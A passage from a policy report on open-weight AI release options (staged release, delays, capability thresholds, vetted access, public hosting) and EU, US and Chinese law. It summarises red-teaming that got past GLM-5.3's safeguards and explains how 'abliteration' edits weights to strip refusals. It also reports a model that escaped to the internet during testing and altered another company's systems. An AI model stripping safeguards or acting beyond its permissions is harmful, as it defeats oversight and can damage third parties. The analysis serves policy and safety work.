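Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems, several of which matter especially for public projects. One is that a filter that recognises only English terms would miss the same facts in Indonesian or Catalan, and many public models exist to serve languages that companies neglect. Another is that some dangerous abilities are hard to separate from useful ones. A programme that wants its model to help hospitals protect their computers can't remove everything about hacking, and nobody yet knows whether filtering can remove the dangerous abilities while keeping the useful ones.

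Public services also tend to connect models to documents. A benefits adviser, for example, might look up the current rules. A model that is good at this will be good at using any document a person gives it, including a dangerous one. Casper and colleagues know of no tamper-resistant defence that prevents an open model from using dangerous documents. No one has tested, in large models, how much worse a model that lacks the relevant knowledge but has a search tool does than a model that has the knowledge.

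Test results depend on the type of tampering and the settings that testers choose, and there is no common set of tests. Two governments could therefore examine the same model and reach different conclusions, and a developer could add a superficial safeguard that happens to pass.

Tools for tracing copies after release are also weak. Developers can add a watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights or in the model's behaviour, but it often disappears when someone compresses the model or trains it further. Researchers can sometimes tell from a model's weights which earlier model it was built from, but mapping these links among the models on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons with present methods.

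Casper and colleagues expect companies to underinvest in these problems, because any safeguard for an open model resists only some tampering and the benefits go to everyone. This is a standard argument for public funding, which has supported some of the best evidence so far. AISI staff worked on both *Deep Ignorance* and the protein study, and both teams ran experiments on Isambard, a publicly funded British supercomputing service.

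## Forms of release between fully open and fully closed

A public programme that doesn't trust its safeguards to survive tampering has options between publishing the weights and withholding them entirely. It can widen access in steps, delay release for a set period, publish only models below a certain level of danger, lend the weights to institutions it trusts, or keep the weights and run the model as a public service. These options differ in who gets access to what, when they get it, which test comes before access, and what the programme can take back afterwards.

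### Staged release

In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps, reviewing test results and what users have done so far before deciding whether to take the next one. It might start with its own staff and outside testers, open a monitored hosted service, allow fine-tuning through that service, and finally publish the weights. It can withdraw the model at any time before it publishes the weights.

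OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019, when it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, as Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) recalls. It published the smallest version, with 124 million weights, in February and larger ones in May and August. It released the full version, with 1.5 billion weights, in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent computer science graduates had trained and published a model of the same size. Each stage was also hard to reverse because it put weights online, so if the August version had caused trouble, OpenAI could only have held back the November one.

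Developers now tend to release the same model to progressively wider audiences. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* lists monitored access, hosted fine-tuning and early access for vetted defenders as possible steps. The company thinks developers should choose the most open option the evidence supports each time, and move through the steps quickly so that what defenders learn is still useful. Its own Inkling models were not the most capable at the frontier, so this approach has not yet been tested on a hard case.

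Hosting a model before publishing its weights gives problems time to come to light. Meta offered its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 to developers from 9 July 2026. On 5 August, 27 days later, it disclosed that a testing firm's mistake had let the model reach the internet during a security test, and that the model had altered another company's systems. A developer that had published the weights two weeks after launch would already have lost control of the model by then. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and Tech Policy Press argued that this plan was no reason to test it less strictly.

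Good behaviour by users during a hosted stage is weak evidence of how people will use the model once its weights are released, because a careful criminal who knows the operator is watching can wait until then.

### GLM-5.3's two weeks

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. The company had trained the model to find software flaws, and its cyber ability grew faster than Z.ai expected, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. On 14 August, Z.ai made the model available to customers through its coding products and API but held back the weights for about two weeks of testing and hardening. Axios reported that Z.ai reserved some access for selected security partners. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, write that the partners evaluated the model in controlled settings before anyone else could use it. Both accounts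 can be true if the partners started before the launch. Z.ai published the weights on Hugging Face on 28 August.

Until that day Z.ai could have changed the model, suspended customers or cancelled the release. Afterwards it had little control beyond the licence. ilsoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* describes a version with about 744 billion weights whose licence requires some large hosting companies to pass a Z.ai security review. That gives Z.ai some influence over those companies but none over someone who runs the model privately. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that a version with 320 billion weights has a standard MIT licence, which permits almost any use.

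Z.ai's two-week delay sacrificed little benefit. The calculation about waiting assumed, with invented figures, that release brings 1 unit of benefit a month, a dangerous release does 500 units of harm, and the test catches half of all dangers. On those figures, waiting half a month loses 0.5 units of benefit and is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 0.2%. The real loss was probably smaller, because customers could use the hosted model in the meantime. The delay also gave Z.ai time to let partners probe the model, correct obvious weaknesses and stop the release if they found something severe.

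The delay was too short to repair the software that the model could attack. Working with security teams in China, Z.ai had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity. At the launch it had made 53 of them public and was still notifying projects about others. Developers normally keep a flaw secret until somebody has fixed it, but anyone who downloaded the weights on 28 August could start searching for the same flaws. If the projects took the 90 days that Google's Project Zero allows, and users then took 55 days to install half of the fixes, the delay would have had to last 145 days, about ten times as long as it did. Some projects will have been faster, and Z.ai may have contacted some of them before August.

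The two weeks did not produce lasting refusals either. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Kumari reports that they also "abliterated" GLM-5.3, which weakened its refusals but left it able to do most normal tasks. Abliteration compares a model's activations on requests it refuses with those on requests it answers, finds the pattern that separates them, and edits the weights to remove that pattern, without new training. The result comes from a competitor, but it fits what other researchers have found about refusal training in open models.

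CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, 20 days after the weights came out, and Anthropic published its own on 29 September. If either had found a reason to withhold the model, it would have been too late for Z.ai to do so. A developer could avoid this by letting outside evaluators finish and publish their findings before it releases the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic also require organisations to register before using the models best able to exploit security flaws, and this requirement has no end date.

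### Release after a fixed delay

Z.ai announced the approximate length of its delay at launch. A developer can make such a delay a rule, for example by promising to publish the weights of every model six months after its hosted version opens. Users then know when they will get the weights, and the developer can't postpone the release indefinitely without breaking a public promise. The developer can still withdraw the model before that date. A fixed delay doesn't have to include a safety test, although a sensible one would.

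Waiting prevents harm partly because other developers catch up. Suppose a public model would help attackers achieve 6 more successes a year than the best free model, and a company's free model will match it in 3 months. If the programme delays the weights by d months, the release adds

6 × (3 − d) / 12

successes. Immediate release adds 1.5, a two-week delay reduces that to 1.25, and a three-month delay reduces it to zero. Attackers still get the capability after three months, but not from the public programme.

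A fixed delay is hard to set because nobody knows in advance when a free rival will appear. If it takes nine months, a three-month delay leaves six months of added harm. If the model helps with biological weapons and nobody has built better defences, waiting accomplishes very little. A programme could instead publish the weights when a free model of equal ability appears. That rule would limit the harm each release adds, but users could no longer plan around a known release date.

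*Position* (2025) proposes requiring frontier laboratories to publish open "analog" versions of their models after a specified delay that allows for security concerns. Each analog would be capped at a small fraction of the original's size. The paper argues that findings about small models often hold for larger ones, so outside researchers could study safety without receiving the most powerful weights. A public programme could use the small versions in schools or clinics that need to work offline. However, auditors of the small version would not be examining the model that officials use.

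AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) objects to any policy that keeps open models behind closed ones. The essay notes that OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it trailed the closed frontier, and warns that keeping the best models behind paywalls because of speculative risks could create "a new form of digital feudalism". This objection is strong against a company that charges for access and sets no date for releasing the weights, but weaker against a public body that offers the model free until a promised release date.

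### Scheduled releases in exchange for antitrust relief

The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, wants companies to accept a release schedule in return for a safe harbour from antitrust liability. American laboratories are already asking Congress for this protection so that they can cooperate against theft and other security threats. According to Just Security, the law is too unclear for companies' lawyers to let researchers contact counterparts at rival firms about security. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds that existing safe harbours only partly protect agreements between laboratories to slow development, so those agreements may need legislation.

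*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a Manhattan Institute paper by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, proposes that laboratories claiming the safe harbour be required to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule. Each version would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. The public would get weights, though not necessarily those of the best model, and nobody could recall them. The main aim is to compete with China. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, and American ones for 36.5%. Gupta, Fuller and Speer think China leads partly because American releases are one-off events that developers can't plan around.

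A release would have to be strong enough to beat Chinese models, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the intellectual property of existing firms. Gupta and his co-authors admit that few models may satisfy all three conditions. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 probably leaves even fewer. It became much better at cyberattacks as the company improved its coding, so a laboratory that tried to beat it at coding might give its own model similar skills. An evaluator would then have to either fail the model and delay the release, or pass it to meet the schedule.

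Antitrust relief could also strengthen the companies that the open releases are supposed to challenge. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*, a commentary on cooperation between the leading laboratories, argues that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over whether and when a competitor's model can pass it. The Manhattan Institute's use of independent evaluators would reduce that danger if the laboratories did not write the evaluators' criteria. A company could also decline the relief and publish nothing. The exchange might supply public AI with good models that the government did not have to train, but it would not give the public control over them.

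### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a rule for choosing between forms of release. Before testing a model, the programme specifies a danger, a test for it, a cutoff score and the consequence of exceeding that score. It openly releases the weights of a model that scores below the cutoff, and restricts or withholds release of a model that scores above it. The form of release determines what the programme can withdraw later.

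In their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones:

- Green models carry an acceptable risk even after other people have altered them, and the developer can publish the weights.
- Yellow models are tolerable only with precautions, such as staged release, access for vetted researchers and auditors, or a hosted service while the developer considers the weights.
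- Red models cross a red line for a particular danger, such as cyberattacks or biological threats, and the developer suspends the release.

A company with a closed model can respond to a yellow result with identity checks, filters and monitoring. It cannot apply these to downloaded copies, so Tse and colleagues want lower thresholds for open weights. Suppose a closed model can complete a certain attack in 50% of attempts, but the operator's safeguards stop nine out of ten misusers. Misusers then succeed 5% of the time on average, as they would with an open model that has no effective safeguards and completes 5% of attempts. If the closed model's safeguards stopped only half of misusers, the equivalent open model would complete 25% of attempts. The right gap between the two thresholds therefore depends on how well the closed model's safeguards work.

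Tse and colleagues want developers to test what a well-resourced team could do with the weights, because such a team could remove the safeguards and publish the modified model for people with no skill. They weigh the model's abilities together with who might misuse it, where people will use it, and how well society can withstand the harm. A model could therefore move from yellow to green without changing if defenders repaired enough software.

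The framework gives no scores at which a model changes zone, and it relies on an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each factor. This fits the state of the evidence, but it leaves developers a lot of room when they judge their own models. Z.ai helped write the framework, which presents the GLM-5.3 release as an example of choosing the right channel.

A rule that withholds models above a certain benchmark score would have to specify the scoring method, the number of attempts, the computing budget and the amount of extra training. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a figure that probably includes points for partial progress, as CAISI's scoring does. In Anthropic's test, the model built a complete attack in 12% of attempts. A rule that withheld any model scoring over 50% on ExploitBench would apply to GLM-5.3 under the first method of counting but not the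 second.

A fixed threshold can also go out of date. In 2026 Interconnects criticised a possible American rule that would ban or indefinitely delay open-weight models meaningfully above the level of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2. The newsletter expected open models to pass that level within about six months, so a rule aimed at exceptional models would soon routinely affect the leading open developers. A programme can review its threshold regularly and record its reasons, but if it raises the threshold every time a new model approaches it, the threshold will not restrain anyone.

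Some critics doubt the motives behind thresholds. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports the view of David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, that scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture, in which rules entrench the largest companies by making it harder for rivals to release models. A public programme has less reason to favour a closed company, but it might copy thresholds that such a company proposed. It should at least check whether small developers could afford the tests.

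The tests also need people to carry them out. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that one proposed American framework would let developers go ahead if CAISI did not finish its mandatory evaluation by the deadline. An understaffed evaluator would then let models through without approving them. A public programme can avoid this by requiring a finished test before release, but it would also need to fund enough testers to prevent endless delay.

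### Weights lent to vetted institutions

*Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan and colleagues, first issued in July 2025 and posted as a research paper in February 2026, proposes that a model should be as open as its demonstrated safety allows. Most models would still have open weights. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but was clearly useful to science, only credentialed researchers could download it. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, without receiving the weights. If no form of release was safe, the developer would not release the model.

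They leave the thresholds to government AI safety institutes, working with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. One method they suggest is the safety case, a structured argument in which the developer makes specific claims about a model's safety and supplies evidence for each. This puts the burden of proof on the developer. Defenders of open weights can reasonably object that no current test shows that a model is safe, so a strict evaluator could keep any capable model closed indefinitely.

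Özcan and colleagues also acknowledge that one careful developer achieves little if another publishes a similar model. They contrast Anthropic, which had flagged a high risk of helping with weapons in its closed model Opus 4, with DeepSeek, whose open model R1 scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure the same danger. Tiers would work much better as a shared standard, which Özcan and colleagues recognise will take time.

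A public body could lend weights to a university. The university would apply, naming the researchers and the project, and agree to keep the file on secured machines. The public body would send a copy after testing the model and checking the applicant. The university could then study the model's internals, fine-tune it and run it offline. It would promise to delete the file when the project ends, or earlier if the public body asks.

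The public body can withdraw permission, but it cannot easily check that every copy has gone. A borrower can also leak the weights, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model, and the danger grows with the number of borrowers. If each one has a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

where n is the number of institutions. It is about 10% with 10 borrowers and 63% with 100. A programme that wants to include many universities would do better to bring them into a sandbox. Özcan and colleagues cite UK Biobank, a store of health data from half a million volunteers, as a model for vetting borrowers. UK Biobank has itself moved much of its research onto an online platform, where scientists analyse the data without taking a copy away.

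Who may borrow the weights matters as much as how securely they keep them. If the ministry that runs the model approves applications, it can reject its critics. An independent board could reserve places for investigative groups, journalists working with technical experts, and small universities less well known than the usual applicants. Vetting would still exclude the unknown student who might have found a flaw nobody else thought to look for.

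### A publicly run hosted service

A public body can also keep the weights private and let everyone use the model. Residents use it free or at cost, public agencies connect their software to it, and companies pay for heavier use. The body tests the model before release, but it can accept more uncertainty than it could with open weights, because it can correct or withdraw the model for everyone at once. It must still protect the weights from theft.

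Such a service would give advocates of public AI much of what they want. People who could never run a strong model themselves could use one, and no company could take it private. The cost depends heavily on how people use it. If a million residents each ask ten questions a day, and an answer averages 500 tokens, the service produces 5 billion tokens a day. At an assumed 1 dollar per million tokens, that is 5,000 dollars a day, or about 1.8 million dollars a year. Tasks in which a model works by itself for hours would cost far more.

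The hardest problem is monitoring. To notice someone planning a cyberattack, the operator has to examine what people ask, and many people will ask about their illnesses, debts or political opinions. Some will trust a company with this information more than they trust the state. The service could delete most conversations quickly, let automatic filters flag a small number, and require a court order before officials could link a conversation to a name. These rules would make misuse somewhat harder to detect.

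Users would also depend on the operator. A government might close the service to save money or change its answers before an election. Legislators can reduce these risks by giving the weights to a body outside the ministry, such as a national library or an audit office, and by limiting the grounds on which ministers may suspend the service. They could also require the operator to announce every change, keep old versions available for testing, and give independently chosen auditors supervised access to the weights. These measures would not help a hospital that had lost its internet connection, or a foreign city whose residents were not entitled to an account.

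Filters on a public service could block defenders, as they did at Hugging Face. To avoid this, the operator could give a less restricted version to security teams and software maintainers it had approved in advance. Those defenders would then have a model comparable to those of attackers, as requested in the industry letter that Microsoft published, but they would still have to send their records to the operator's machines.

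### The designs compared

The table scores each design while its restrictions are in force, with immediate open weights for comparison.

| Design | Outside inspection | Local use | Independence from the operator | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights at once | High: anyone can examine the weights | High, given the hardware | High | None |
| Staged release, before the last step | Medium: partners may get deep access, others test the service | None for most people | Low | High |
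| Fixed delay, before the date | Low, unless auditors get early access | None | Low, but with a date for its end | High |
| Capability threshold | High below the line; above it, as in the restricted form chosen | High below the line; above it, depends on the form | High below the line; above it, depends on the form | None below the line; above it, depends on the form |
| Weights lent to vetted institutions | Medium to high: borrowers can examine everything in the weights | Medium: borrowers only | Medium: borrowers choose their own tests but need approval | Low to medium: nobody can prove that all copies have gone |
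| Publicly run hosted service | Low alone; medium with a sandbox and independent auditors | None | Low, though law can limit the operator | High |

After a staged release reaches its last step, or a fixed delay ends, the scores become those of open weights.

Suppose a country trains a national model and decides in advance to withhold the weights if the model, with its refusals removed, takes over a simulated company network in more than 20% of attempts. It succeeds in four of the first ten. A model with a true success rate of exactly 20% would do at least that well about 12% of the time, so the testers run it 40 more times. It succeeds in 20 of the 50 attempts in total, while the best freely downloadable model succeeds in five of 50. The national model has crossed the threshold, and releasing its weights would give attackers a better tool than any they can already download.

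The programme opens a free hosted service with filters and gives approved security teams a less restricted version. It lends the weights to three universities that an independent board has chosen, and lets other researchers use a sandbox. It publishes the training code and the general training data but withholds the exercises that taught the model to attack software, because somebody could use them to train another model. It also trains a smaller version for schools and clinics, and publishes those weights because the smaller version completes none of the attacks even after tampering.

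Every three months the testers compare the large model with the best free one and check how many of the flaws the large model found have been repaired. The programme must either publish the weights or explain publicly why it is withholding them for another three months. If a company releases an equally capable model after six months, the main reason for withholding the weights no longer applies.

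Until then, residents can still use the best model the country paid for, and the public still controls it. Outsiders can examine the model, but only people approved by the board or the sandbox's managers can run the most thorough tests. Businesses and local governments can adapt the large model if the service offers fine-tuning, but they can freely alter only the small one. The programme gives up universal access to the large model's weights, so it cannot claim recognition for that model from the Digital Public Goods Alliance. A clinic that must keep patients' records in the building has to use the small version or download a stronger model from a foreign company.

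## Who has the authority to decide, and what the law requires

The national programme in that example set its own threshold for withholding the weights, but the model's engineers, a regulator or a panel of citizens could have set it instead. Defenders and critics of open weights both call their preferred answer democratic, which they can do because they use the word differently.

### Four meanings of democratising AI

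Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, separate four aims that companies often run together:

- Democratising use means making AI tools available to more people, cheaply and without much training.
- Democratising development means letting more people help to design, build and adapt AI.
- Democratising profits means spreading the money that AI earns beyond the companies that own it.
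- Democratising governance means giving the people whom AI affects a say in decisions about the other three.

*Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) examined machine-learning papers that invoked democratization and found that three-quarters gave no goal for it. Among those that did, the main goal was wider access and use.

Publishing weights directly helps people use and develop AI, since they can run and adapt the model without asking permission. The effect on profits is harder to predict. A programme that publishes its model forgoes fees it could have spent on the public, while cloud companies earn money by hosting the free copies. Seger and colleagues discuss other ways to share the profits, such as taxes or a "windfall clause", a promise companies would make in advance to give away part of any enormous future profits.

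A parliament's vote to publish a model's weights is as democratic as any other, but it also decides the matter for every future electorate. A later parliament can repeal a law, but it cannot withdraw the published weights or limit who uses them.

Seger and colleagues conclude that governance takes precedence over the other three aims. They argue that wider access is good when the people it affects would choose it, and that these people would sometimes choose limits, as with certain medicines and laboratories that handle hazardous material. In their example, few people outside the pharmaceutical industry would benefit from having an AI tool for discovering drugs, and somebody could use it to find new poisons. A laboratory could keep the tool to itself and make the resulting medicines available to everyone.

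This argument needs a way to find out what people would choose. Legislatures already exist, but their authority stops at the border. Open consultations attract people who already care about the subject. Seger and colleagues see more promise in assemblies chosen by lot to resemble the whole population, whose members hear from experts before they decide. The aim is a decision that people accept as fair even if they disagree with it. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scale for judging how far an organisation has handed such decisions to a democratic process, and cites early experiments by Meta and Anthropic.

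An assembly could sensibly decide how much added risk a country should accept in return for openness, but it could not judge whether a test of a model's hacking skill was sound. It would need to meet before the programme trains the model, since a few months of deliberation after training would delay every release.

### A collective decision or a copy of one's own

Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, has argued that developers should not decide alone whether to publish the weights of very capable models. If a release could hurt people everywhere, those people have a claim to a say in the decision through their governments. A developer gains attention, customers and goodwill from a release but bears little of the harm. This imbalance also affects public developers, because a ministry that has promised a national model will want to be seen delivering it.

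Defenders of open weights reply that collective control usually means control by whoever runs the state or the company at the time. Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-model company Stability AI, objected to "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". The Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, argues that open models help prevent a top-down system that lets a government interfere with people's access to information. Citizens who have their own copy of a model don't have to trust the operator's promises, and a government has a reason to treat citizens well if it knows they can stop using its system.

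In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that members of a failing organisation can complain, which he called voice, or leave, which he called exit. People can use voice to improve a hosted service under parliamentary oversight, and downloaded weights also let them exit. Hirschman thought the threat of exit could make complaints more effective, but that easy exit could also weaken them. If the parents who care most about education move their children to private schools, the public schools lose their best critics. Similarly, universities and hospitals that run their own copies may stop pressing the ministry to improve the service everyone else relies on.

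The right to leave with a copy of a model is also unequal in practice. CSET, Georgetown University's research centre on security and technology, counts less dependence on a handful of rich companies among the possible benefits of open models. But with a model as large as Kimi K3, mostly organisations can use that right.

A small translation model poses little danger, so its release does not need a national vote. A standing rule that such models are open is enough, and letting people keep copies does almost no harm. A community may still have a claim on other grounds, as speakers of te reo Māori do over recordings of their own voices.

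The case for a collective decision is much stronger when a model could guide someone through making a pathogen. Even a unanimous national parliament would be deciding for foreigners who had no vote. But the fear of concentrated power also grows, because a monopoly on a more capable model is worse. For example, a government that alone held a model able to break into most phones could spy on its opponents. A capability threshold therefore does nothing to address this fear.

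The threshold changes whether release is a good remedy. Publishing the phone-hacking model would let citizens study it, but would also make it available to every other government and criminal gang. Dividing control among several bodies is safer. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), Bengio proposed a network of publicly funded, non-profit laboratories under multilateral oversight, partly so that no single company or government would hold the power.

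Divided control protects people only while the government obeys its own laws, whereas a downloaded copy keeps working after the government stops obeying them. Someone who thinks official abuse is more likely than a catastrophic attack by outsiders can therefore reasonably set the threshold higher. But if a model could start a pandemic, having a copy would not protect that person from others who had one too.

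### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has binding rules specifically for open models. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their providers a year later. A public authority can be a provider, and offering a model as a free download can count as placing it on the market. The Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, but a programme that serves schools and companies could not rely on that exemption.

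The Act excuses some openly released models from part of the paperwork. To qualify, the provider must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute it. The Commission's 2025 guidelines rule out licences that allow only research or require large users to make a separate agreement, so Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3.1 Pro would probably fail. The guidelines do accept proportionate restrictions aimed at serious dangers to public safety, so they allow more restrictions than the Digital Public Goods Alliance's standard does.

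The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, based on factors such as its size, test results and number of users.

| Duty | Open weights under a free licence, no systemic risk | Hosted model or restrictive licence, no systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
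|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy and public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation, attack testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

Below the threshold, then, a public programme that withholds its weights for safety has more paperwork than one that publishes them.

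Apertus shows where today's public models fall. Training a model that uses all its weights for every token takes roughly six operations per weight per token, two to make each prediction and four to work out the corrections. The largest Apertus has 70 billion weights and trained on about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴

That is about 63% of the threshold. The Swiss consortium can keep the exemption in the EU unless the Commission designates the model.

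A capstone model probably could not stay below the European threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimate that the Chinese models with the most training compute used about 2 × 10²⁵. But training compute can be a misleading measure for mixture-of-experts models. A model with 2 trillion weights that used 50 billion at a time and trained on 20 trillion tokens would need only 6 × 10²⁴ operations, despite being nearly 30 times as large as Apertus. It would not be presumed to pose systemic risk, so the Commission would have to designate it for the systemic-risk rules to apply.

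A programme that loses the exemption can still publish its weights, but it has to evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. Providers that sign it agree to decide in advance how much systemic risk they will accept and to hold back any model that exceeds that level. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code takes into account the difficulty of monitoring open-weight models after release, and encourages their developers to focus on pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to people who build on the model.

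The Act also lets the Commission order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For a hosted model, the order would work much as the American one did with Fable and Mythos, but it would come too late for copies of published weights that people had already downloaded. A European regulator that wants to prevent harm from an open model therefore has to act before release, and the threshold gives it a reason to examine the model by then.

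These duties mostly do not apply to public programmes that adapt somebody else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, the adapter becomes a provider only if the fine-tuning takes more than about a third of the computing used to train the original. A ministry that fine-tuned Qwen on a few thousand examples would use far less than that.

### The United States

American policy has let developers decide whether to release weights. The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) described the choice between open and closed release as "fundamentally up to the developer". It argued that open models had strategic value because they could become global standards, and it asked the government to support them, for instance by helping start-ups and academics get computing power. The plan also told CAISI to evaluate advanced models for security risks, but it set no level of danger above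 which a developer should withhold weights.

The US government became more willing to intervene in AI in June 2026. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes an executive order that asked developers to voluntarily submit advanced models for government review up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. The order also called for classified tests of cyber ability. That month, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, then rescinded them while reserving the right to reconsider.

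Kimi K3's release in July shifted the debate to Chinese open models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the administration considered sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distilling American models. Companies that build on open models objected, as they had in their July letter. Amodei also opposed a ban and acknowledged that one would shield companies like his from competition. He wanted mandatory testing, tighter chip controls and action against large-scale distillation. Of these, only testing addresses what a model can do after its release.

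The testing framework that followed does not do what he asked. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework but did not publish the document, the tests or a starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The next day, officials told American companies that the framework would exclude Chinese open-weight models, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a summary of American press reports by the Chinese state agency Xinhua, adds that American open-weight models were also excluded. Only closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities would go to the government, though officials might review open ones later if their abilities increased sharply.

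If these reports are right, the government is testing closed models, which their operators can still withdraw, but not open models, which nobody can withdraw. One reason is that a voluntary American programme has little influence over Moonshot, but that does not explain why American open models are exempt. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours. His worry about speed is reasonable, but it applies equally to the closed models that the government decided to test.

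An American public programme could therefore publish a model that outperformed every other free one without federal testing beforehand. CAISI could examine it afterwards, as it did with GLM-5.2. State law requires a little more. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, makes anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations publish a report on it by the time of release. Its heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, a threshold few non-profit laboratories reach.

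Congress has mostly considered how to promote American open models. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would have the Commerce Department identify barriers to their adoption and publicly compare them with models from "foreign adversaries". The department would also assess the adversaries' models for censorship, weak safeguards and help with weapons. *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026) mentions no comparable security assessment of American models, although a dangerous ability is no safer in an American model. The subcommittee approved the bill on 1 September and sent it to the full committee.

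A second bill, the FRONTIER Act, would do more about safety. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that it would require developers of the most capable models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent reviewers. It would also override some state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bill's Democratic author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it to preserve stricter state laws and might go ahead without her Republican partner. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before the new Congress opens in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

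### China

China's leaders support open models but insist on being able to control them. In a July 2026 speech in Shanghai, Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi's next theme was security and controllability, and that China's 2023 rules on generative AI already require equal emphasis on development and security. Webster infers that officials did not regard the release of models such as Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk, since they could have stopped it. He does not expect fear of dissidents to change their minds, because the state already monitors online communication, but he thinks a serious cyber threat to Chinese interests might.

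Two months after he wrote, the commerce ministry proposed the export controls on large models. Some of the measures it announced on 16 October took effect at once, and a developer must now register with the ministry before exporting any of the 40 listed technologies. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, lists licensing model weights abroad among the actions that require registration. Registration informs officials but is not a licence. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) relays a claim by a social media account linked to state television that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a late-November summary by the law firm Akin, says it is unsettled which activities companies must register.

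The licensing rules were still a proposal on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). The draft would prohibit the export of AI technology for generating malicious code that can attack critical infrastructure and meets certain technical thresholds, and of models trained on what the state calls "core data". Models trained on the less sensitive "important data" would need a licence, except for some in which such data make up no more than 0.1% of the total. Global Times, a state newspaper, defends the plan in *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), which describes the automatic licences for open releases as "immediate approval upon filing".

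If the final rules work that way, most open releases will continue, and officials will have a list of them and a procedure they could slow down or stop. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposal as showing that Beijing can shut off the supply, even though it is not doing so now.

The ministry's reasons partly match the proliferation objection. Its spokesperson cited the danger that non-state actors would use the technology against infrastructure and government systems, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). ChinaTalk, however, counts the controls on frontier models among those meant mainly to protect intellectual property. Both motives support the same rule for now, but they would support different rules for an old model that was commercially worthless and still dangerous.

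China's proposal and the American framework treat hosted models and weights in opposite ways. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, notes that the Chinese controls would apply when weights go abroad, but not to access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Under the reported terms of the American framework, officials review hosted models but not the weights. The Chinese proposal restricts the form of access that a developer cannot take back, though it mainly protects Chinese interests and would not stop a model from spreading within China.

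European and Asian public programmes have no duties under these rules unless they develop models in China, but the rules may still affect them. If the next Qwen model needs a licence that officials are slow to grant, the team behind SEA-LION will have to keep using the old version or find another base model.

### When other developers release anyway

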